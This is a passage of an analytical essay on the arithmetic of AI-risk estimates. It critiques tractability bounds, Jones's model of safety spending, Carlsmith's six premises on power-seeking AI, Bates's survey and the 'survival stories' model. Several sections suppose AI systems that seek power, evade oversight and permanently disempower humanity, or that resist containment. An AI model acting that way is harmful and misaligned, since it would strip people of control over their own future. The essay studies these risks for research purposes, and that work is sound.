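2. A problem ten times less tractable gains 1% per doubling. It would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach 10%. Most problems that are solvable at all do better than this. With 1,000 times the resources, humanity would surely have more than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony.
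3. For a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, one doubling would be enough. Large, neglected problems are rarely that easy.
4. Most problems therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling.

The upper limit holds for any pattern of returns, because nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. The lower limit depends on logarithmic returns. Step 2 is an inference from what ten doublings would achieve together to what the next one would achieve, which works only if all ten contribute equally. Cotton-Barratt derived that pattern from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and it doesn't hold under other assumptions. Under the uniform prior in the earlier example of a problem costing up to $1 trillion, ten doublings from $1 billion make success certain, but the first has only a 0.1% chance of success, a tenth of the supposed minimum.

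Kwa excludes problems whose returns are far from logarithmic, problems that may be unsolvable even in theory, and problems that nobody has a plan to attack. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove many of the cases in which a funder would most want to know how low tractability can go. General alignment may be one of these cases. Dickens thinks that nearly all current alignment proposals avoid the hard parts of the problem and won't work, which is close to saying that nobody has a plan of attack. Anyone who shares that view can't rely on the hundredfold range for alignment.

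Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) relies partly on the bound to compare improving the future with ensuring survival. It treats the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century and F is how good the future will be if we avoid it, relative to the best feasible future. If S is 80% and F is 10%, removing 1% of the shortfall in F does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of the shortfall in S. Other plausible inputs give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and Forethought settles on roughly 100. Forethought then guesses that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, says these roughly cancel, and concludes that work on F is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival.

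Multiplied together, those figures favour work on F by a factor of 10 to 1,000, so the stated conclusion is much more cautious than the arithmetic. The two causes would be level only if work on F were 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable, which a hundredfold range rules out. Forethought says that if its case fails, it probably fails on tractability. It also gives more weight to two other arguments: work on AI takeover looked hopelessly speculative a decade ago and has since become tractable, and early work can help by building a field.

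A fixed limit on tractability can also make a problem look better when it is defined more broadly, as contributors to the same forum have pointed out. Suppose a funder merges a manageable problem with one that is equally neglected, 1,000 times as important, and impossible to make progress on. The money still pays for the same work. The merged problem's true tractability is 1,000 times lower, which offsets the gain in importance. But a funder who believes that tractability can't fall by more than a factor of 100 will rate the merged problem ten times higher than the original.

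### Earned bounds and guessed bounds

Modellers can fairly reply that a bound reflects knowledge, even when nobody has measured the quantity. People know that some values are absurd, and if those values are left in, a few enormous draws can dominate the mean. This defence works when the modeller can state the knowledge behind the bound.

Published measurements are the clearest justification for a bound. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for simulation modellers, shows how to build a log-normal distribution for a quantity such as a relative risk from a study's 95% confidence interval. The end points would have been different if the study had found something else. Logic can also justify a bound, as with the 100% limit on tractability.

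A track record gives weaker support, because it depends on which cases people remember. The rise of AI safety as a field is good evidence that an area can look hopeless and then become tractable. But it is little help in estimating how often this happens, because areas that stayed hopeless get less attention. Forethought also argues that because we know so little about an unexplored area, its expected tractability can hardly be very low. The arithmetic is right, since a 10% chance of ordinary tractability makes expected tractability at least a tenth of the ordinary level. But the 10% is a judgement, and for some problems it may be far too high.

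The cost ratio in Dickens's model has less support. Dickens turns "a little easier" and "a lot easier" into 3 and 30, and it is hard to say what evidence would have made the upper end 300 instead. A discussion below the post makes that upper end look doubtful. Dickens argues there that once researchers can align AI with human values, the technical problems of aligning it with animal welfare are "pretty much solved", which suggests a technical cost ratio well above 30. Developers would still have to be persuaded to include animals when many people won't want them to, and the cost of that could be almost anything. A commenter suggests instead that concern for all sentient beings may be easier to instil than specifically human values, and would protect humans as well. If so, the two projects overlap too much for a ratio of separate costs to mean much.

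Experiments are beginning to provide evidence, but not yet about the ratio. In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic documents expressing concern for animal welfare, and a control model on documents about urban density. After further training to follow instructions, the first model scored 55.7% on a benchmark of harm to animals and the control scored 44.8%. Developers can therefore shift how a small model answers questions about animals. To get a cost ratio from this result, we would need to know whether the method works on an ASI and what general alignment costs, but the ratio was meant to cancel out the cost of general alignment.

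The field-building multiplier is easier to investigate. Dickens thinks there may be a way to estimate it empirically, and funders could start by tracing how much spending early grants later attracted in comparable fields. The estimate would only need to be precise enough to show whether the multiplier averages more than about 1.5. Above that, with the other inputs unchanged, alignment-to-animals is the better way to help animals.

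## How does the assumed spread of risk decide what to spend?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. He concludes that in most of the scenarios considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk can be justified, even for a society that cares only about people alive today. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year. Global spending on this risk was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate in a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing*.

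### The decision and the risk function

Jones models society as one representative person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. The period lasts T years, and at its end a one-time catastrophe either kills everyone or doesn't happen. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of life for those who survive, β discounts the future by 1% a year, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety adds as much utility as it would if consumed.

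The answer depends on how fast spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 · exp(−αNx).

With no spending, the risk is δ0. Unlimited spending would lower it to (1 − φ)δ0, so φ is the share of the risk that money can remove. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α is the effectiveness of their total spending. Few people have an intuition about α, so Jones derives it from a more familiar quantity, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. This gives αN = −T ln(1 − ξ), or roughly ξT.

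| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation (uniform) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk is realised, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

US agencies use about $10 million per life when they set safety rules. Jones lowers this to $7.5 million because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the risk arrives. After discounting, this value is about 120 times a year's consumption. Willingness to pay to eliminate the removable risk is then φ × δ0 × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP at the baseline.

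Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar isn't worth its cost. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. The exact optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones changes one input at a time, the optimal share stays above 5%. It is 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%.

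By the same rule, Jones concludes that society should spend nothing if the risk is very small or if spending can do little to reduce it. For example, if φ or ξ were five times smaller, the left side would fall to 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. The best spending would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

To allow for uncertainty in all five inputs, Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million draws from the ranges in the table and solved for the best share of GDP to spend in each. The best share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% in 65.1%. These results support the claim about "most of the scenarios". Jones's January 2025 draft said it "is optimal" to spend that much in most scenarios, and the March version softened this to "can be justified".

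### Changing only the prior on δ0

Jones calls the range from 0 to 2% "relatively conservative", and its ceiling is below the median estimates of 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in a large survey. But the uniform distribution over that range is a separate assumption, as the earlier example with the same ceiling showed.

With the other inputs at baseline, the approximate rule gives zero spending when δ0 is below about 0.33%. This happens in 17% of draws under Jones's uniform prior and about 82% under a log-uniform prior from 0.0001% to 2%. The 82% is recalculated from Jones's rule, and Jones does not report it. Under the exact equation, the threshold is a little lower, at 0.24%, and the shares of draws with zero spending fall to 12% and 78%.

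Changing the prior on δ0 has much the same effect when the other four inputs vary as they did in Jones's analysis. A recalculation with the uniform prior reproduces Jones's 33% of draws with zero spending. Switching to the log-uniform prior, with no new evidence about AI, raises that share to 82%, so "most scenarios" then favour spending nothing. The share of draws that justify spending at least 1% of GDP falls from 65% to about 17%.

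A higher ceiling has the opposite effect. When Jones drew δ0 uniformly from 0 to 10%, the mean share rose to 20.7% and the proportion of draws with zero spending fell to 12.8%. The table shows both changes, using the exact equation with the other inputs at baseline. Its last column gives the best share for someone who must choose once, without knowing δ0. All the figures are recalculations.

| Prior on δ0 | Draws with zero spending | Average of the best shares | Best single share |
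|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 2% | 12% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Log-uniform, 0.0001% to 2% | 78% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Uniform, 0 to 10% | 2% | 29.6% | 32.6% |
| Log-uniform, 0.0001% to 10% | 67% | 6.6% | 14.3% |

Jones could object that a floor of one in a million gives too much weight to levels of risk that almost no expert believes in. That is a fair argument against this log-uniform prior, but it relies on expert opinion. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the forecasters with strong records gave a median of 0.38% for the whole period to 2100, just above the threshold. A prior centred on their view would put many draws on each side of the threshold.

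### Averaging over draws is not choosing

In the bottom row of the table, spending nothing is optimal in two thirds of the draws, yet the best single choice across all the draws is to spend 14.3% of GDP. The two results differ because each draw describes a society that knows its own δ0, and so can spend nothing when the risk is tiny and a great deal when it is large. A real government has to choose before it knows how large the risk is.

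Climate economists ran into this problem earlier. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain that the modeller in a simulation of this kind doesn't know which value to enter, but the policymaker inside each run faces no uncertainty. Averaging the policies from these runs therefore assumes that society will learn the true value before it acts. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared such averages with the best policy for a decision maker who does face the uncertainty. In their climate model, the averages could even get the direction of uncertainty's effect wrong, showing it as a reason for a weaker policy when it was a reason for a stronger one, or the reverse.

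In Jones's model, the expected benefit of spending is proportional to δ0, so someone choosing once needs only the mean of δ0 to choose correctly. The uniform prior up to 2% has a mean of 1%, which gives the baseline answer of 15.8%. The log-uniform prior with the same ceiling has a mean of 0.2%, just under the threshold for spending anything, so the best single share is zero, even though the best shares for each draw average 2.5%. Raising the log-uniform prior's ceiling to 10% raises its mean to nearly 0.9%.

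The share of draws that favour spending thus depends heavily on the prior's shape and floor. But the amount a government should spend depends on the prior's mean, which for a log-uniform prior is determined mainly by the ceiling. Neither the "65% of scenarios" figure nor the 82% that a critic might cite therefore measures the strength of the case for spending.

The best share to spend isn't proportional to effectiveness, so it depends on the whole distribution of effectiveness, not just the average. If all five inputs are uncertain and society has to choose once, the best share is about 10.6% under Jones's own priors, rather than 8.1%. With the log-uniform prior on δ0 up to 2%, it is about 0.9%. It stays above zero because spending might be far more effective than the baseline assumes.

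Lemoine and Rudik accept averaging over draws as a way to test how sensitive a model is to its inputs. Jones uses the simulation partly for that purpose, to illustrate that the main result is robust. But the paper's conclusion presents the mean of 8.1% as a recommended budget, which is harder to defend.

### Ten years of effect for one year's cost

An assumption built into the equations matters even more than the prior. At the baseline, society would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Yet the model's best policy spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total, to remove two thirds of it. That cost is several times what the benefit is worth by Jones's own measure.

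The discrepancy comes from T. Ten years of spending reduce the risk ten times as much as one year does, and the equations include this through αN. But they set one year's lost consumption against the value of life, when the person gives up consumption in all ten years. If the cost also counts every year, T cancels and the condition for zero spending becomes

ξ × willingness to pay < 1.

At the baseline, the left side is 0.3 instead of 3, so the best amount to spend is zero. Comparing the cost and benefit in dollars leads to the same conclusion. In Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, while reducing the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points is worth $18,750 per person at $7.5 million per life.

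With this correction, spending is worthwhile at the baseline only if δ0 exceeds about 2.4%, which is outside the range Jones simulated. Under Jones's uniform priors, the best share to spend is zero in about 85% of draws instead of 33%. A log-uniform prior would raise that percentage further but would no longer reverse the conclusion.

After the correction, an initial risk of 5%, in line with the survey, would still justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones also considers a modest concern for future people, equivalent to one more generation the size of today's population. This raises the baseline share from 15.8% to 29.5% in the published equations, and from zero to about 5% in the corrected ones. However, both cases lose one attraction of the original argument, which was that a selfish society should spend heavily even if the risk is estimated conservatively.

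### What the risk function leaves out

In Jones's function, more spending never raises the risk, because φ and α can't be negative. In practice, safety research might raise it. A method that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them more useful, and developers may respond by deploying them sooner or building stronger ones. A simple way to include this possibility is to let φ range from −0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Its mean then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the best single share in the published equations falls from 15.8% to 8.3%.

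The function also treats safety as something society buys separately, while AI development carries on as before. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The trade-offs of extra safety work depend on where its computing power comes from. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it delays the benefits of better AI and prolongs the exposure to risk at each level of capability. Gan finds that uncertainty about how well safety research works matters more if the research also advances capability, because that changes which policies are feasible for a regulator. Jones's x does not distinguish between these sources of computing power, or between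 safety research that advances capability and safety research that doesn't.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised the same issue about which options the model includes in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Jones had earlier modelled how intensively to use AI when it brings both growth and a risk of extinction. In the 2025 paper, he instead takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on safety. Lashkari doubts that policymakers can separate the two decisions, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, an account of the conference where Jones presented the work, goes further, saying that the only known way to reduce the risk at present is to slow AI improvement dramatically. If that is right, the main cost of safety is the growth society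 gives up, which could be much larger or smaller than any research budget.

The initial risk, δ0, also comes from outside the model. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work of this kind assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. An account of those incentives would change δ0, but the model can't provide one.

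### The value of a life and the aversion to ambiguity

In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on the paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but questions whether a value of life taken from car safety or COVID-19 applies to extinction. That value applies only if the loss of all humanity equals the sum of the individual deaths, and people may not see it that way. A country that pays for vaccines can also give them to its own citizens first, whereas protection from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay.

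To see what governments actually pay, Chevalier looks at asteroid defence. The calculation has four steps:

1. Without any defence, the annual chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States or a substantial part of it is about 2.4 in a million.
2. US efforts, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path, have perhaps halved that chance. Over ten years this removes a risk of 12 in a million.
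3. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected deaths avoided.
4. The programme cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million. If Chevalier's figure replaces it in Jones's published rule, the left side falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best amount to spend at the baseline is zero.

The $0.75 million depends on how the risk is counted. About two fifths of the 2.4-in-a-million risk comes from asteroids large enough to destroy a city, and the calculation treats one that lands in the United States as if it killed the whole population. Excluding these asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million per life, still far below Jones's. The assumption that the risk would be halved is also a guess, as Chevalier says.

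Past budgets may not show what safety is worth. Chevalier accepts that Jones's figures may be right about what society should spend, and treats the asteroid figures as evidence of what it does spend. The gap could mean that people care less about extinction than adding up the lives at stake would imply. It could also mean that voters can't judge very small probabilities, or that countries free-ride on each other's spending. Only the first explanation is a reason to place a lower value on preventing extinction in the model. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 9% of US adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, which suggests that indifference isn't the main cause.

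Lashkari's other objection is that Jones's method maximises expected utility, which requires a single probability for each outcome. Many people dislike acting on probabilities they don't trust, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. For these people, Lashkari suggests considering every probability that seems possible and choosing the action with the best worst case.

Preparing for the worst case favours more spending if only δ0 is in doubt. The worst case in Jones's range is then a risk of 2%, for which the published best share is 23.2%. But φ is also in doubt, and its range includes zero, so the worst case becomes a 2% risk that no amount of money can reduce. A person preparing for that spends nothing, so the result again depends on the end of a range that nobody has measured.

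Lashkari also notes that the model includes only one spending decision, whereas a government would learn about the danger as AI develops and could adjust its spending. That favours starting with a modest budget, particularly if early research shows how effective further research would be.

### Jones's defence and the first $100 billion

Jones doesn't defend any exact figure. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The August 2025 slides describe $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". This is a much weaker claim than saying that the right amount is 8.1% or 15.8% of GDP, and it could be true even if the model's calculation is wrong.

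Whether it is true depends mostly on the curve linking spending to risk. Jones sets ξ by asking how far spending a full year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would lower the risk, and the exponential function then fixes the effect of every smaller sum. At the baseline, spending $100 billion costs about $294 per person and lowers the risk by about one in 90,000. That reduction is worth $87 per person, or about 30 cents per dollar spent.

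Suppose instead that the benefit grows with the logarithm of total spending, as Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb suggests, starting from the $100 million spent in 2024 and reaching the same effect at $30 trillion. The first $100 billion would then produce more than half the benefit of the full $30 trillion. The benefit from that $100 billion would be worth about $10,000 per person, or $35 per dollar spent, and further spending would be worthwhile until the total reached about $500 billion.

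The two curves match at $30 trillion, which nobody will ever spend, but differ by a factor of more than 100 at $100 billion, an amount someone might spend. No data supports either curve. But funders could learn something about the lower end of the curve by tracking what the next few billion dollars of safety research achieve, whereas they can't learn about ξ this way.

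## Why do multi-step estimates come out low or high?

Jones's model takes the initial risk of catastrophe as an input. Many published figures for that risk come from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, as in the three-step example at the start.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one is conditional, that is, the chance of a step once all the earlier steps have happened. For two steps, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and longer chains extend the same rule. The steps don't have to be independent. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide the question into steps, and that choice strongly affects the result for someone who has no evidence about any step and answers 50% every time.

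| How the modeller divides the question | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps must all happen for a catastrophe | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Four safeguards must all fail | 0.5⁴ | 6% |
| Six things must all go right for humanity to survive | 1 − 0.5⁶ | 98% |

A person with consistent beliefs could not hold all three views. Anyone who puts catastrophe at 1.6% puts survival at 98.4%, and so can't also give a 50% chance to each of six successes that survival requires. Dividing the estimate into steps changes the answer only when people give figures they haven't checked against one another, which is easy to do for events that nobody has seen.

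### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known model of this kind. It estimates the chance that, by 2070, humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power.

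| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
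| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". Low and high probabilities for the premises gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind.

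In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, and Bates could find no revised figures for the premises. Small increases across the premises would have been enough. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value (from 65% to 75%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) doubles the total to 10.3%. Raising only the third premise, from 40% to 80%, has the same effect.

Many later estimates share this structure. Bates searched two online forums for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave each step a probability. Of the eleven found, one was Carlsmith's and the other ten were reviews that put new numbers into Carlsmith's premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also maps its own claims onto those premises. If the structure has a bias, all of these estimates may share it.

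### Does dividing a question lower the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the mistake of making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. Carlsmith's report describes three ways this can happen.

People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't give a six-step event more than about 53%, a ten-step event more than about 35% or a twenty-step event more than about 12%, whatever the evidence.

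People may also estimate later steps without imagining that the earlier ones have happened, which can make the total too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and a catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 10% chance if control is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Before anything happens, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, which raises the chance of the second to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct total is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

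A multi-step estimate can come out low because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, a developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

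Nate Soares pressed the objection further in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares took a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, where Carlsmith had given 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplying them gives a 77% chance of catastrophe instead of about 5%. Soares suspected that even 77% was too low, partly because quick estimates for a question split into stages hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy, and partly because a catastrophe might not need all three premises to be true.

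Carlsmith replies that some events do require many conditions, and that an argument with few premises can hide them. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better. Reluctance to give any step a high probability can also push an estimate up. Someone who lists six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe, and gives each at most a 90% chance, will put the chance of catastrophe at 47% or higher.

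Carlsmith rewords the argument three times in an appendix: once with fewer premises, once as claims that things will go well, and once with both changes. Every version gives about 5%. This is weak evidence against a bias, because Carlsmith already had the six premises in mind and tried to keep the numbers consistent. The three-premise version gives 4.6%, against 5.1% for the original, although it should give at least as high a total, since any scenario that meets all six premises also meets those three. The gap is small enough to ignore, but it shows how hard it is to keep two divisions of one question consistent, even when the author is trying to. A better test would give each version to different people.

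### How a survey produced 1.6%

Bates used nearly the same structure in 2022 to argue that people were overestimating the risk. The essay, which was entered in a contest run by a funder called the Future Fund, begins with a survey of 42 readers of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but took the invention of advanced AI for granted, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where someone deliberately orders an AI to destroy humanity. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave a risk of 18.7%.

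Bates then applied a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord developed for the Fermi question. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, then it multiplies the six answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

The results cluster at the low end because a low answer changes a product more than a high one does. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. Bates argues that people overlook this when they think about chains of uncertain steps, because they expect high and low answers to cancel out.

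However, this asymmetry doesn't lower the average risk. When a computer draws the answers independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the arithmetic means, however widely the answers vary. The headline figure of 1.6% is a different average, the geometric mean of odds. Bates converted each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied all the odds together, took roughly the 5,000th root and converted the result back to a probability. The 1.6% matches the figure for six coin tosses only by coincidence.

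In a discussion of the essay, Bates also gave the results of multiplying each person's own six answers together.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing different people's answers across steps nearly halves the arithmetic mean. This suggests that people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, as in the example of easy and hard control. A draw that combines a pessimist's answer on one step with an optimist's on the next may describe a view that nobody holds. Bates found modest correlations between the answers, and considered an error of about half tolerable when the estimates vary by more than a factor of ten.

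The choice of average matters much more, changing the result by a factor of six or seven. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to answers near zero. A single draw with zero risk would make the geometric mean zero, so Bates replaced any answer of 0% with 1%. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates also did a basic check of the model's structure by merging some of the steps, which left four parameters. This reduced the share of very low results but hardly changed the geometric mean. A larger structural problem, which Bates notes, is that the model considers only the AI system that comes closest to causing a catastrophe, although containing one system may not contain the next. If ten systems each carried an independent risk of 1.6%, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be 15%.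 Bates planned a second essay on structural uncertainty and expected its conclusions to be more conventional. Bates looked to a larger project then under way, Modeling Transformative AI Risk, for a fuller map of how the steps depend on one another.

### Which average should a decision use?

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.6%.

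Among 1,000 civilisations in this position, about 500 would face the low risk, and on average fewer than one of those would be lost. The other 500 would face the high risk, and about 100 of those would be lost. Roughly one civilisation in ten would be lost overall, so a government that can't tell which group it belongs to faces a 10% risk. If protection were worth buying at any risk above 5%, a government relying on the geometric mean would wrongly turn it down. As in Jones's model, someone who has to choose once needs the arithmetic mean.

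The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's forecasts of the same event. It did better than the arithmetic mean in two large tests on past forecasts, and it preserves the difference between 99% and 99.99%, which an arithmetic mean almost erases. The right choice therefore depends on what Bates's 5,000 draws represent. The geometric mean is defensible if they are opinions to combine, but the essay describes them as worlds we might live in, and the chance of catastrophe across possible worlds is the arithmetic mean of the chances in each world.

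When readers raised this objection, Bates still weakly preferred the geometric mean but agreed that there was a case for either. With the arithmetic mean, the survey's estimate is 9.6%, or 17.3% with each person's answers kept together. The Future Fund's estimate was 15%, so these figures would have given it little reason to change its mind.

Bates considers the spread of results more important than any average, and recommends that funders find out whether the real risk is high or low. In the two-scenario example, a government that learned the answer could spend heavily if the risk was high and very little if it was low. This advice depends on whether some discoverable fact separates the two cases, such as whether developers can reliably contain a system that resists them. If no such fact exists, "an even chance of 0.1% or 20%" means the same as about 10%. Disagreement among survey respondents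 doesn't show that one exists.

### Counting safeguards instead of steps

In 2025 Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approached the question from the other side. They ask how humanity might survive, and give four answers:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
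- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable systems that have destructive goals.

If these four are the only ways to survive, the chance of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the ones before it failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, but their chances of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ only about threefold.

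As Kate Vredenburgh notes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, debates about AI usually assume that humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not. Cappelen and colleagues reverse this, which they say puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%", because a lower estimate requires too much confidence in the survival stories. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of saving it if the plateaus fail, to keep the chance of destruction at or below 5%.

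Two safeguards with a 50% chance of success each already give a combined 75% chance, so these figures are less demanding than they sound. If all four safeguards are equally likely to succeed, each needs only a 53% chance to bring the total risk below 5%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether these safeguards should get slightly more or slightly less than even odds, and dividing the question into steps doesn't settle that.

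Cappelen and colleagues do offer arguments on that point. They consider a period of a few thousand years, during which a ban or system of oversight would have to keep working. Even if safety methods usually stay ahead of new capabilities, the dangerous intervals when they fall behind would add up. These arguments could justify probabilities well below 50% for some safeguards, and they support the 5% figure better than the arithmetic does. But because the period is so long, their result isn't comparable with Carlsmith's, which stops at 2070.

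### The same ignorance, divided further

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, asks what someone with no evidence should conclude from the four-safeguard model. Some methods of oversight use AI to watch AI, and these fail if alignment has failed, because the watching AI must itself be aligned. Grossi therefore splits the original 50% chance that oversight succeeds equally between methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, then removes the first group, which leaves a 25% chance of success. A further split removes methods that amount to banning powerful AI, and a catch-all safeguard can stand for survival stories that nobody has thought of.

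| Version of the model, starting from 50% for every safeguard | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| Four safeguards | 6.25% |
| Oversight split in two | 9.4% |
| Oversight split in three | 10.4% |
| Four safeguards and one catch-all | 3.1% |
| Four safeguards and four unknown ones | 0.4% |

The highest figure is about 27 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same evidence about AI. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible number or range for the catch-all, and so probably none for the total.

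One can object to the rise to 9.4% because Cappelen and colleagues had already defined the 50% as the chance that oversight works once alignment has failed. Grossi applies the 50% to oversight in general, then calculates how much of that chance remains once alignment has failed. Both use 50% to express ignorance, but about different statements, much like using a uniform prior on x or on log x. Grossi acknowledges that the rule of giving equal probability to possibilities one can't tell apart is controversial.

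Grossi also objects that the model treats the safeguards as barriers in a line, when in practice attempting one can weaken another. Suppose an accident leads governments to attempt a ban, AI research loses its funding, and someone builds a powerful system anyway. The methods for overseeing it may then be out of date. Say that oversight fails 50% of the time if nobody has attempted a ban and 70% of the time after a failed attempt, and that the technical plateau and alignment each have a 50% chance of failing. Without an attempt, the chance of destruction is 12.5%. With an attempt that has a 20% chance of success, it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%, so attempting the ban raises the risk. The multiplication rule can account for this, but only if the modeller considers how the ban failed.

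Dung, in another reply to the paper, argues that incomplete lists can still provide bounds on the chance of destruction. Leaving out survival stories makes the estimate too high, which gives an upper bound, while leaving out destruction stories makes it too low, which gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. As an example of a neglected survival story, Dung suggests that many powerful AI systems with different goals might keep one another in check.

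Cappelen and colleagues agree that their model gives an upper bound in principle, and are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that their list misses much. They compare it with predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of the reasons for not coming. The comparison favours them because it relies on long experience of friends missing parties, and nobody has comparable experience of civilisations surviving extremely powerful AI.

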